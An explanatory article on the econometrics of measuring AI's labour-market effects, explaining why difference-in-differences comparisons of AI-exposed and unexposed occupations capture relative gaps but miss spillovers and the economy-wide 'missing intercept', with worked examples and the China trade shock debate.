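# Why comparing AI-exposed and unexposed groups can miss economy-wide effects of AI

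## How comparison-group studies of AI work

Economists who study how artificial intelligence affects jobs, wages and output mostly compare groups. They sort workers, firms or places by how much of their work AI can do, then check whether the more exposed have fared differently from the less exposed since the technology spread. Such a comparison measures the gap between groups. A finance ministry forecasting tax receipts usually wants the change in the total, which can differ from the gap in size and even in sign.

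### The path nobody observes

The effect of AI on employment is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without AI. Nobody can observe this no-AI path, so every method for measuring AI's effect has to estimate it.

The crudest way to estimate what employment would have been without AI is to assume it would have stayed at its pre-AI level. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while interest rates were rising and employers were still dealing with the aftermath of the pandemic, so any change since then combines the effects of all three. In a 2026 report on the labour market, economists at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, contrast AI with COVID-19. Unemployment jumped so abruptly in early 2020 that the cause was clear without elaborate statistics. They suggest AI may be more like the internet or trade with China, whose effects build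 up slowly while trade policy and the business cycle also affect unemployment.

Studies usually use a comparison group to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy. If a recession affects bartenders and programmers equally, subtracting what happened to bartenders from what happened to programmers removes the effect of the recession. The remaining difference may be the effect of AI. This method needs a way to assign workers to groups and a rule for the subtraction.

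### How researchers score exposure

Researchers construct their own measures of how much of each occupation AI can do, because no statistical office publishes one. Most start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper rates 19,265 task descriptions from roughly a thousand occupations on whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality.

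A task gets the label E1 if the model alone would help enough, E2 if the model would help enough only with extra software built on top of it, and E0 if it would not help enough either way. Human annotators who knew the models well labelled broad work activities and some individual tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled every task separately.

An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. The α score counts only E1 tasks. The β score, which most later studies use, also counts each E2 task as half, and the ζ score counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6.

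These numbers measure only technical feasibility. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately made no distinction between AI that replaces a worker and AI that makes the worker more productive, and they describe their 50% threshold as "somewhat arbitrary". They also concede that the method produces some odd results. Barbers, for example, come out fairly exposed because it does not weight tasks by their importance to the job. The share of US workers with more than half their tasks exposed also varies widely with the choice of score, from about 3% by the annotators' α labels to 19% by β and as much as 49% on the widest definition.

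Another approach looks at what people do with AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used an automated tool to match each of a million conversations with Claude to the O*NET task it most resembled. They counted a task as having AI use only if it appeared in at least fifteen conversations from at least five accounts. The tool also classified conversations as automation, where the user hands the task over, or augmentation, where the user and model work on it back and forth.

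Conversation logs don't always show whether someone is using AI for work. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from somebody on a diet. The logs also don't show what users did with the answers. The sample covers only one company's product and leaves out its business customers.

Some researchers combine the two. Anthropic publishes a measure called observed exposure, which starts from the tasks that the 2023 scores rate as feasible and keeps those with enough work-related traffic on Claude. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use half, and an occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. The two sources can disagree sharply about a single task. The 2023 scores rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but the Anthropic economists had not seen Claude do it. On the combined measure, 30% of US workers score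 zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, and this 30% can serve as a comparison group.

Researchers must also decide how to turn scores into groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) rank occupations by β score and, separately, by Claude usage, then divide each ranking into fifths. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a fixed threshold, counting a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Around 42% of current US jobs meet that threshold. Other researchers compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. This is closer to measuring real use, but firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may have been growing faster anyway. All of the exposure scores also become outdated as the models improve. This is a particular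 concern for the 2023 scores, which Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe as still a central input to the debate.

### Difference-in-differences

Once researchers have chosen the groups, they typically use difference-in-differences (DiD), which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the idea to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

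Suppose employment stands at 100 in both exposed and unexposed occupations before AI. Some years later, it is 96 in the exposed occupations and 103 in the unexposed ones.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| Unexposed occupations | 100 | 103 | +3 |
| Difference | 0 | −7 | **−7** |

The unexposed group's gain of 3 is used as an estimate of how much the exposed group would have gained without AI. Exposed employment would then have reached 103. It is 96, so the estimated effect of AI is minus 7. A before-and-after comparison would have given minus 4, because it assumes that employment would not have changed without AI.

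If the study's assumptions hold, the minus 7 is an estimate of the effect on the treated, meaning the change in exposed occupations relative to what would have happened in them without AI. "Treated" here means exposed to AI.

Real studies have hundreds of occupations and dozens of months, so researchers do the subtraction with a regression. The usual form is the two-way fixed-effects regression:

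$$Y_{it} = a_i + \lambda_t + \delta\,(D_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for unit $i$ in period $t$, such as employment among paralegals in March 2025. The unit fixed effect $a_i$ is a separate constant for each occupation and absorbs permanent differences in level, such as there being far more cashiers than actuaries. The time fixed effect $\lambda_t$ is a separate constant for each period. It absorbs whatever changed equally for all units, such as the effect of a recession, and this includes anything AI itself changed for everybody. $D_i$ is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, and $Post_t$ is 1 once AI has arrived and 0 before. Their product therefore equals 1 only for exposed occupations after AI arrives, and its coefficient $\delta$ is the DiD estimate. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the outcome that the other terms don't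 account for.

In the example, $a_i$ is 100 for both groups, $\lambda_t$ is 0 before AI and 3 after it, and $\delta$ is −7. The unexposed group ends at 100 + 3 = 103 and the exposed group at 100 + 3 − 7 = 96. With two groups and two periods, the regression gives the same estimate as the hand calculation, but it is more convenient and also provides a standard error.

Many studies use the exposure score itself as $D_i$ instead of dividing units into groups, so $\delta$ becomes the change per unit of exposure. This is useful when hardly any occupation scores zero. But Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that comparing highly exposed with mildly exposed units requires a stronger condition than the ordinary one. The two would have to have moved together without AI, and also if both had received the same mild exposure.

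### Parallel trends

The ordinary condition is parallel trends: without AI, the average outcome in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Write $Y_{it}(0)$ for the outcome unit $i$ would have had in period $t$ with no treatment. Then the assumption is

$$E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] = E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0].$$

Researchers can measure the right-hand side, the comparison group's change without AI, from the data, but they can't observe the left-hand side, which is how the exposed group would have changed without AI. In the example, the parallel trends assumption is that exposed occupations would also have gained 3 without AI.

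The groups can differ widely in level without breaking the assumption. Just before ChatGPT's release, according to Anthropic, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree. The assumption fails when a difference between the groups makes them react differently to the same event. Expensive credit may hurt software firms more than restaurants. During the pandemic, people in face-to-face jobs lost far more work than people who could work from home, and jobs that can be done from home tend to be the ones AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore check their comparisons against interest-rate exposure, remote work and education.

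Researchers usually support the parallel-trends assumption with a pre-trend test, which checks whether the two groups were already diverging in the years before AI. If they were, the comparison is doubtful. Finding no divergence makes it more credible, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that these tests often have low power and so can miss a real divergence. Groups that moved together until 2022 could also have diverged afterwards for reasons unrelated to AI.

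### No interference

DiD also assumes that one group's treatment does not affect the other group's outcome, though this assumption gets much less attention. Economists call it no interference or, in the formal literature, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). An effect that violates it is called a spillover.

Comparison-group studies assume that an occupation's outcome depends only on its own exposure to AI. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation, which writes the outcome as $Y_{it}(1)$ with AI and $Y_{it}(0)$ without it. Roth and colleagues write that this "rules out spillover and general equilibrium effects." Baker and colleagues give the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. Comparing death rates across counties requires assuming that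 expansion in one county has no effect on deaths in neighbouring counties.

In the employment example, no interference means that AI caused none of the comparison group's rise from 100 to 103. Suppose instead that copywriters who lost work to AI took jobs in cafés. AI then caused some of that rise, so the 103 is no longer a measure of what would have happened without AI, even though the calculation still gives minus 7.

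Parallel trends and no interference are separate conditions, and either can hold without the other. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists both, along with a third condition, no anticipation, which would fail if, for example, employers froze hiring before AI arrived because they expected it. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) restates parallel trends for settings with spillovers, as an assumption about how the groups would have moved if no one had been treated, and so with nothing to spill over. Two groups can meet that assumption and the comparison can still go wrong once treatment begins and its effects spill over.

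A pre-trend test provides no evidence about interference, or spillovers between the exposed and unexposed groups, because it uses data from before AI. Neither group had been treated in those years, so each group's earlier trend would be the same whether later spillovers turned out to be zero or very large. A study that reports ten years of closely matched pre-trends is therefore as vulnerable to spillovers as a study that reports none.

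### Why a widely used technology strains the comparison

For many treatments, it is a reasonable approximation to assume no interference, meaning that treating one group doesn't affect the other. A study might compare fifty people in a large city who took a training course with fifty who applied but didn't get a place. The course may raise the participants' earnings, but fifty people are too few to shift the city's wages, rents or prices, so the comparison group is unaffected.

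The approximation gets worse as the treated share grows. General equilibrium effects work through changes in prices, wages, incomes or interest rates across the whole economy. When a technology changes the demand for labour in 42% of jobs, to use Penn Wharton's figure, wages in the other 58% are unlikely to stay the same, because the two groups of workers compete for some of the same vacancies and buy each other's output. The size of these effects is an empirical question, and they may be small in some cases, but researchers can no longer dismiss them on the ground that the treated group is tiny.

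A second difficulty is that AI reaches so many occupations that few people are entirely untreated. Eloundou and colleagues put about 80% of US workers in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks are exposed. In the logs Handa and colleagues examined from the winter of 2024–25, about 36% of occupations already showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. In 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues described adoption among US workers as approaching 50%. The comparison group in most AI studies is therefore less treated rather than untreated.

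Eloundou and colleagues conclude that language models have the traits of a general-purpose technology, a class that includes printing and the steam engine. Economists recognise such technologies by their spread across the economy, their continuing improvement, and the further inventions and spillovers they produce. If language models belong to this class, spillovers are part of what makes them important, and a study design that assumes no interference between groups will leave part of their effect unmeasured.

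The tension is greatest for transformative AI, meaning AI that can change the whole economy's growth rate, labour market or division of income. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to assume such AI exists and work out the consequences. They described it in one instance as a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster. An economist could still rank occupations in that economy by exposure and subtract one group's change from another's. But AI would also affect bartenders, at the bottom of the ranking, by changing their customers' incomes and by taking over other people's jobs, leaving those people to compete with bartenders for work.

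## Why a comparison recovers the gap but not the overall change

In the worked example, employment fell from 100 to 96 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 103 in unexposed ones, so difference-in-differences gave minus 7. That number is compatible with AI having destroyed 7 jobs, 21 jobs or none. The total depends on what employment would have been without AI, which can't be determined from the comparison.

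### Three no-AI paths with the same gap

Suppose parallel trends holds perfectly, so both groups would have ended at the same level without AI. The table shows the effect of AI for three possible values of that level.

| Level both groups would have reached without AI | Effect on exposed | Effect on unexposed | Gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | −7 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| 99.5 | −3.5 | +3.5 | −7 | 0 |
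| 110 | −14 | −7 | −7 | −21 |

If both groups would have reached 103 without AI, the usual reading is correct: AI eliminated 7 jobs in the exposed occupations and didn't change employment in the others. If both would have fallen to 99.5, perhaps in a mild recession, AI moved 3.5 jobs from the exposed group to the unexposed one without changing total employment. If both would have risen to 110 in a boom, AI reduced employment by 14 jobs in the exposed occupations and 7 in the unexposed ones. The unexposed occupations could lose jobs if, for example, laid-off office workers stopped eating out and restaurants cut staff.

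If the shared no-AI level is $N$, the effects of AI are $96 - N$ in the exposed group and $103 - N$ in the unexposed one. Subtracting the second from the first removes $N$, so the gap is always minus 7. Adding them gives a total of $199 - 2N$, which can take almost any value depending on $N$. If $N$ were 95, AI would have added 1 job in the exposed group and 8 in the unexposed one, but a study would still report a gap of minus 7.

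A larger sample, even one with thousands of occupations, would make the estimate of the gap more precise but provide no information about $N$. The confidence interval around minus 7 describes only the uncertainty about the gap.

Only the no-interference assumption justifies choosing the path on which both groups reach 103. Anyone who presents minus 7 as the number of jobs lost is assuming that AI had no effect on the unexposed group, and the comparison provides no evidence for that.

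### The missing intercept

The same result holds for any number of groups and any range of exposure. The economist Benjamin Moll derives it in a set of lecture slides, using government spending and regional GDP. The algebra is identical for AI exposure and employment. Suppose that

$$y_{it} = a + b\,x_{it} + c\,X_t + e_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is employment in occupation $i$ in period $t$, $x_{it}$ is that occupation's own exposure to AI, and $X_t$ is the average exposure of all occupations in that period. $e_{it}$ covers everything else and averages zero across occupations. The coefficient $b$ is the change in an occupation's employment when its own exposure rises and average exposure stays the same. $c$ is the change when average exposure rises and the occupation's own exposure stays the same, so it contains the spillovers and general equilibrium effects.

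To find the effect on the whole economy, average the equation over all occupations. The individual exposures average to $X_t$ and the errors to zero, which leaves

$$Y_t = a + (b + c)\,X_t.$$

Raising average exposure by one unit therefore changes average employment by $b + c$.

The usual regression also has a time fixed effect, and $X_t$ is the same for all occupations in a period, so the time fixed effect absorbs it. The regression becomes

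$$y_{it} = \lambda_t + b\,x_{it} + e_{it}, \qquad \lambda_t = a + c\,X_t,$$

and it returns $b$. The term $c\,X_t$ has disappeared into $\lambda_t$, along with recessions and anything else that affected everyone. Economists call it the missing intercept, because the comparison recovers the slope of the line relating exposure to employment and leaves its height unknown.

In the worked example, exposure after AI is 1 for half of the economy and 0 for the other half, so $X_t$ is 0.5. The slope $b$ is minus 7 and the time effect is a rise of 3. The three paths differ only in how that 3 breaks down:

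| No-AI level | Rise in the time effect | $c$ | $b + c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 3 from other causes, 0 from AI | 0 | −7 |
| 99.5 | −0.5 from other causes, +3.5 from AI | +7 | 0 |
| 110 | +10 from other causes, −7 from AI | −14 | −21 |

Without the time fixed effect, changes in $X_t$ could help to explain changes in employment, but so could every other national event since 2022. Researchers use comparison groups to avoid this problem.

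The coefficient $c$ can have either sign. In Moll's example, it is positive if regions that receive government money spend some of it on goods from elsewhere, and negative if a boom in one region draws workers away from the others. Moll also gives an extreme case in which extra spending has no effect on GDP in the regions that receive most of it and reduces GDP in the rest. Comparing regions would then show a positive relationship between spending and GDP, even though the spending had reduced national GDP.

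Interest rates alone can produce a large $c$. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, describe a simplified country whose regions don't trade with one another but share a central bank. If interest rates don't change, an extra dollar of government spending in one region raises output there by a dollar. But when the government spends more nationally, inflation rises, the central bank raises interest rates, and households everywhere spend less. National output then rises by $1 - \theta$ per dollar, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends partly on how strongly the central bank reacts. Comparing regions gives an estimate of 1 whatever the value of $\theta$.

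For AI and employment, $b$ is probably negative in the most exposed occupations. A positive $c$, which could arise if displaced workers found jobs elsewhere, would reduce the loss, and a negative $c$ would add to it.

### The China trade shock

Economists have debated the missing intercept most thoroughly in the case of trade with China. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied how rising Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 affected American workers. They compared 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that share a labour market. A zone's exposure depended on which industries it had specialised in beforehand, so a furniture town was much more exposed than a university town. American demand also affects how much the US imports, so they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China.

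The more exposed zones had higher unemployment, lower labour force participation and lower wages than the less exposed ones. Autor and colleagues multiplied this regional slope by the national rise in import competition to get a national figure. In their main specification, this accounts for a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment over the period. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) gives the benchmark estimate for 1990–2007 as 21%, or roughly 1.5 million manufacturing jobs. In a 2025 piece for Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, Autor and the same two colleagues put the loss for 2000–2007 alone at 1.5 to 2 million.

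In the notation above, the calculation gives $b\,X_t$, which equals the national effect only if $c$ is zero. Albrecht notes that Autor and colleagues recognised this problem and offered the number as a benchmark, though people who quote it often omit that caveat. There are many reasons $c$ might not be zero. For example, if the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in response to factory layoffs, or the dollar weakened, every zone would have gained something and the time fixed effects would have absorbed the gain.

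Later researchers, including Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* (2023) and Ugolini (2026), have tried to estimate what the scaling leaves out. Spencer Lyon and Michael Waugh, whose result Albrecht reports, built a model with a national labour-supply response.

| Estimate | Change in jobs | Jobs counted | Treatment of the common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, scaled up | −1.5 million | Manufacturing | Set to zero |
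| Adão and colleagues | About −3 million | All | Shrinking regions drag down their neighbours |
| Ugolini | Loss about 60% smaller than without spillovers | Manufacturing | Demand moves to less affected regions |
| Lyon and Waugh | About +1.5 million | All | More people choose to work |

Some of the estimates cover only manufacturing jobs, while others cover all jobs. A factory worker who moves to a warehouse reduces manufacturing employment by one but leaves total employment unchanged. The losses of 1.5 million and 3 million could therefore both be right if industries outside manufacturing also shed workers. But Adão and colleagues contradict Lyon and Waugh, since both count all jobs and they disagree about whether the effect was positive or negative.

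Adão and colleagues could detect some spillovers in the regional data because those spillovers affected some zones more than others. They added measures of how exposed each zone's neighbours were and how much the zone spent on the kinds of goods that China was exporting to the original regression. Zones with badly hit neighbours had weaker wages and employment, even after accounting for their own exposure. Zones that bought more of the newly cheap goods did no better than others. With both measures included, the difference in employment growth between a zone at the 75th percentile of harm and one at the 25th rose from 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

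This still doesn't give a national total. Every zone can affect every other, so 722 zones have over half a million possible effects on one another, far too many to estimate separately. Adão and colleagues therefore used a trade model that generates all of these effects from a handful of parameters, and chose the parameters that best matched the regional data. Their large national loss comes from three features of the fitted model:

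- Production costs rise in a region as its employment shrinks, which harms the firms that remain.
- People are quick to leave work when wages fall.
- Cheaper imports do little to draw people back into work.

When they replaced these features with more conventional assumptions, the national employment effect fell almost to zero. They reject the conventional version because the observed differences in employment between zones were about 4.5 times as large as it predicted.

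That is a good reason to distrust the conventional model, since there is little reason to trust a model on the rest if it gets the measurable part wrong. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 3 million, because two models can match the regional gap equally well and still disagree about the common part. The equation that Adão and colleagues estimate also has its own constant, which would absorb, for example, a national change in interest rates that the model leaves out. Their January 2023 draft puts the loss at around 3 million jobs, but Albrecht quotes their figure as 2.2 million.

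Ugolini used the same number of commuting zones and reached the opposite conclusion about spillovers. Ugolini estimated trade costs between zones from road, rail, water and air networks. When a factory in one zone closes, its suppliers lose business, which makes the shock worse. But its American competitors elsewhere gain customers and expand, and in Ugolini's estimates this effect is stronger. After more than a decade of work on a shock with good data, it is still unsettled whether spillovers worsen or soften it.

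The key assumption in Lyon and Waugh's model is about how the number of people who want to work responds nationally. Albrecht describes them as open about the fact that regional data don't pin down this response, because comparisons between regions identify only differences. Their positive national figure shows that a large regional loss is compatible with a national gain, but it doesn't measure that gain.

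Some of the disagreement about China comes from whether studies count exports, not from the missing intercept. *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock*, an AEI article, discusses work by Feenstra, Ma and Xu that counts American exports as well as imports. In a version that ends in 2007 and uses instruments like those of Autor and colleagues, import competition eliminated 671,000 jobs and exports added 1.2 million. Counting exports changes the question from the effect of Chinese imports to the effect of trade more broadly. Researchers studying AI face a similar choice about whether to count the jobs involved in building data centres.

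### Two ways to estimate the missing part

Moll guesses that no general solution exists and that each application will need its own. All of the available methods add structure that the comparison lacks. A full model like the one Adão and colleagues built adds a great deal, while two other methods are designed to need less.

*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf 2020) starts from the idea that firms respond to demand in the same way whoever the buyer is. If households spend more because of a tax rebate, firms hire, prices move and taxes eventually adjust. If the government buys the same goods in the same amounts and finances them in the same way, hiring, prices and taxes should respond in the same way too. Wolf calls this demand equivalence. It is useful because economists have decades of evidence on how increases in government spending affect the economy.

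Researchers using this method first compare households to find how much a rebate directly raises spending. They then use national data to find how private consumption responds to a similar rise in government purchases, and add the two effects. Suppose a rebate directly raises household spending by $100 billion. If an extra $100 billion of government purchases normally leaves private consumption unchanged, the missing intercept is zero and the total effect is $100 billion. If such purchases normally reduce private consumption by $30 billion, the total effect is $70 billion.

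Wolf found that output rises about one-for-one with government spending and that private consumption barely moves. The missing intercept for tax rebates is therefore close to zero, and comparing households gives nearly the right estimate of the national effect. In a later version of the paper, Wolf reaches the same conclusion for deficit-financed stimulus checks.

Demand equivalence needs three main conditions. Households and the government must buy the same final good, they must borrow at the same interest rate, and both cases must have the same effect on how much people want to work. The comparison in the first step must also be free of spillovers. Wolf considers this plausible for comparisons between households or firms, but not between regions.

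Matthes and colleagues use the uneven effects of a national shock to work out when the shock happened. When US military spending rises, some states receive much more of the money than others. In their stylised example, Virginia gets more than Wisconsin. If earlier research has established how much more, and how strongly local output responds, then a national spending shock should raise spending and output in Virginia relative to Wisconsin in known proportions. The researchers look for this pattern in every year of the data to reconstruct the history of the shock. They can then check how national output changed each time the shock occurred, which gives an estimate of $b + c$.

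This requires two assumptions beyond those of an ordinary regional comparison. A few national shocks must explain most of the movement that states share, and those shocks must be uncorrelated with one another. Matthes and colleagues use the regional evidence as a loose Bayesian prior (a starting estimate that the data can revise), so errors in the earlier research affect their results less.

The method gave very different results on two datasets. The first covered annual military spending by state from 1967 to 2006. Earlier studies suggested that a dollar of government spending raises national output by about 80 cents, with a 90% range of 38 cents to $1.55. Adding the state data changed the estimate only slightly, to 91 cents, with a range of 46 cents to $1.41. The second dataset had quarterly figures for US counties, and with it the method found that stock market wealth had large and statistically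 significant effects on national employment and wages.

### Whether either method would work for AI

Wolf's method doesn't carry over to the main effect of AI. Unlike a tax rebate, which changes how much people buy, AI changes how many workers a firm needs to produce a given amount, and no government purchase does the same. The method rests on a broader principle that any two shocks that disturb the same markets by the same amount should set off the same reactions. Applying this principle to AI would require an earlier technology that affected the same occupations in similar proportions and whose national effect economists have already measured. Office computing is perhaps the nearest candidate, but it spread over decades while much else was changing, so its missing intercept is just as hard to find.

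The method's other conditions fit AI poorly too. Wolf's results are accurate for small shocks, and AI may be a large one. One of the known errors, which arises because people work less when they feel richer, is negligible mainly when the shock is brief, but AI's may be long-lasting. Studies of AI exposure also compare occupations whose workers compete for some of the same jobs, so their estimates probably include spillovers, which the method's first step requires them to exclude.

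Demand equivalence might still help with the effects of AI investment, since Wolf extends it to investment and companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips. A researcher could use evidence on government spending to estimate how the rest of the economy reacts to this investment. The estimate would be rough, because data centres need specialised equipment that governments buy in quite different proportions, and it would leave out the effects of the AI once it is running. In any case, the near-zero intercept for tax rebates is no reason to expect the same for AI.

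The approach of Matthes and colleagues is more promising in principle, because it doesn't require the shock to be a change in demand. Occupations and counties differ in their exposure to AI, and researchers have monthly or quarterly data on many of them, so the setting is closer to the stock market application than to the military one. But the method relies on a shock that rises and falls repeatedly, as military spending and share prices have. AI use has mostly risen, and ChatGPT is only four years old, so there are few separate episodes to study. Anything else that has trended in one direction since 2022 could be mistaken for the effect of AI.

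The joint method also requires that the occupations most exposed to AI are not unusually sensitive to other national shocks. That is doubtful, because AI exposure overlaps with remote work and exposure to interest rates, both of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues check for. Their checks address the gap between groups. Any remaining correlation between AI exposure and sensitivity to other shocks would do more harm in the joint method, because it would distort the reconstructed history of the AI shock and therefore the estimate for the whole economy.

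Economists could avoid much of this problem with an instrument, an outside event that changed national AI use and nothing else. Studies of government spending often use military build-ups as instruments, but even these are contentious because a geopolitical crisis may also make households cautious. For AI, the obvious candidate is the release of an unexpectedly capable model. But employers may take months or years to reorganise work around a new model, and by then developers will have released several more, making the first model's effect hard to isolate.

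## What happens when treated and untreated units share a market

Sellers in the same market face the same price, so when AI raises one seller's output, it also changes what the others earn. Minton and Mulligan (2024) use this link in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* to work out how the difference between treated and untreated sellers relates to the effect of treating all of them.

### An industry where everyone adopts and everyone earns less

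Their example is an industry such as farming, where all sellers offer the same product and some become more productive. Suppose each seller initially produces one unit and sells it at a price of 1, and AI raises a treated seller's output by 20% at no extra cost. The price elasticity of demand is −0.5, so buyers want about 0.5% more when the price falls by 1%. If average output per seller is $Q$, buyers take all of it at a price of $P = Q^{-2}$.

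When half the sellers have AI, average output is 1.1 and the price falls to $1/1.1^2 = 0.826$. A treated seller earns 1.2 × 0.826 = 0.992 and an untreated one earns 0.826.

| Share of sellers with AI | Price | Treated revenue | Untreated revenue | DiD | Effect on the treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.996 | 1.195 | 0.996 | +0.199 | +0.195 |
| 50% | 0.826 | 0.992 | 0.826 | +0.165 | −0.008 |
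| 100% | 0.694 | 0.833 | none left | none | −0.167 |

When half the sellers in the industry have AI, those with it earn 0.8% less than they did before, and those without it earn 17.4% less. A difference-in-differences study comparing the two groups would still find that AI raised revenue by about 0.165 per seller. Once every seller has AI, revenue is 16.7% below its starting level. That loss is the scale effect, the effect of treating everyone in the market compared with treating no one.

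The DiD estimate has the right sign for a seller deciding whether to adopt AI. One seller is too small to move the price, so adopting raises that seller's revenue by 20% whatever the others do. Every seller therefore has a reason to adopt, but when they all do, each earns less revenue than before. Buyers get 20% more of the product and spend 16.7% less in total, so the fall in revenue doesn't mean AI has made the economy poorer.

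When few sellers have a technology, DiD nearly equals the effect on the treated, but it can still be far from the scale effect. With 1% of sellers treated, the price falls by only 0.4%, which barely affects each untreated seller. DiD and the effect on the treated are both close to +0.2, while the scale effect is still −0.167. Spillovers that are tiny for each seller can also be large in total. Out of 100 sellers, the one with AI gains 0.195 and the other 99 lose a combined 0.395.

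Minton and Mulligan show that DiD and the scale effect have opposite signs in this industry only if demand is inelastic. If the elasticity were −2, treating everyone would raise revenue by 9.5%. With either elastic or inelastic demand, treated sellers earn exactly 20% more than untreated ones, because they sell 20% more at the same price. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from that percentage gap whether AI raises or lowers everyone's revenue.

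### The matrix of direct and spillover effects

The general framework has two groups and two possible treatments. Let $T$ be the outcome of the treated group and $K$ the outcome of the comparison group. Let $t$ be AI given to the treated group and $k$ the same AI given to the comparison group. Four numbers then describe all the effects:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} s_{Tt} & s_{Tk} \\ s_{Kt} & s_{Kk} \end{pmatrix}$$

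The capital letter shows whose outcome changes and the small letter shows who receives AI. So $s_{Tt}$ is the effect on the treated of their own AI, and $s_{Kt}$ is the spillover from their AI onto the comparison group. The other spillover, $s_{Tk}$, is what would happen to the treated group if the comparison group got AI too. Minton and Mulligan define the three effects from these entries:

- The effect on the treated is $s_{Tt}$.
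- DiD is $s_{Tt} - s_{Kt}$.
- The scale effect is $\varepsilon = s_{Tt} + s_{Tk}$.

In the half-treated industry, if AI raises treated sellers' output by a small amount, say 1%, total output rises by 0.5% and the price falls by 1%. Treated sellers' revenue is unchanged and untreated sellers' revenue falls by 1%, so the matrix entries are $s_{Tt} = 0$ and $s_{Kt} = -1$. Giving AI to the other half as well would lower the price by another 1%, so $s_{Tk} = -1$. DiD is therefore +1 and the scale effect is −1.

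The definitions imply that $\varepsilon$ exceeds DiD by the sum of the two spillovers. If $\lambda$ is the share of that sum that falls on the comparison group, then

$$s_{Tt} = \lambda\,\varepsilon + (1 - \lambda)\,DiD, \qquad \lambda = \frac{s_{Kt}}{s_{Kt} + s_{Tk}}.$$

The effect on the treated is a weighted average of the scale effect and the difference-in-differences (DiD) estimate. In the example, the weight $\lambda$ is one half, so the effect on the treated is the simple average of −1 and +1, which is 0.

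A researcher who knew both DiD and the effect on the treated would still have one equation with two unknowns, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$. Suppose a study of employment finds a DiD of −7, and other evidence shows that the effect on the treated is −5. The comparison group must then have gained 2. The scale effect is $-7 + 2/\lambda$, which is −3 if $\lambda$ is one half, +1 if it is a quarter and +13 if it is a tenth. Recovering the missing intercept therefore isn't quite enough, because in Minton and Mulligan's reading it turns DiD into the effect on the treated, not into the scale effect.

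The gap in knowledge comes from $s_{Tk}$, the spillover from giving AI to the comparison group, which hasn't happened yet. The effects of giving AI to the first group, on both groups, have already happened, even if they are hard to measure. In many settings $\lambda$ should be close to the treated share of the market, as it is for the identical sellers above, but judging whether it is requires knowledge of the market.

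The framework also assumes that the gap between the two groups would stay the same if both received the same treatment. Callaway and colleagues set a similar condition for comparing high with mild exposure. The assumption is reasonable for farmers growing the same crop, but much less so for programmers and cooks. When the comparison group already uses some AI, researchers divide the gap in outcomes by the gap in exposure. Minton and Mulligan prove that this ratio gives DiD only if the assumption holds.

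### Substitution inside and outside the market

When a treatment changes prices and the outcome is the quantity sold, difference-in-differences (DiD) measures how treated firms' sales change relative to untreated firms' sales. Suppose AI lets half of all translation agencies cut their prices by 10%. Many customers switch to the cheaper agencies, whose sales rise by 40% relative to the rest. If every agency cut its price by 10%, customers would have no reason to switch between agencies. Sales would grow, say by 5%, only because people translated documents they would otherwise have left alone or moved spending from other things.

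The 40% measures substitution between treated and untreated agencies, and the 5% measures substitution from everything else to translation. If the two groups start with equal sales, the weighted average implies that treated agencies gain 22.5% and untreated agencies lose 17.5%.

Minton and Mulligan prove that this holds generally for consumer demand. DiD gives the elasticity of substitution between treated and untreated goods, whatever the treated goods' share $\lambda$ of spending on the two groups. The scale effect depends on substitution with goods outside the market. Consumer theory doesn't restrict how the two kinds of substitution relate, so a precise estimate of one provides no information about the other. A larger experiment doesn't help either if the market has no frictions. Treating more agencies brings the effect on the treated closer to the scale effect, but it also harms the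 comparison group more, and the gap between the two groups stays at 40%.

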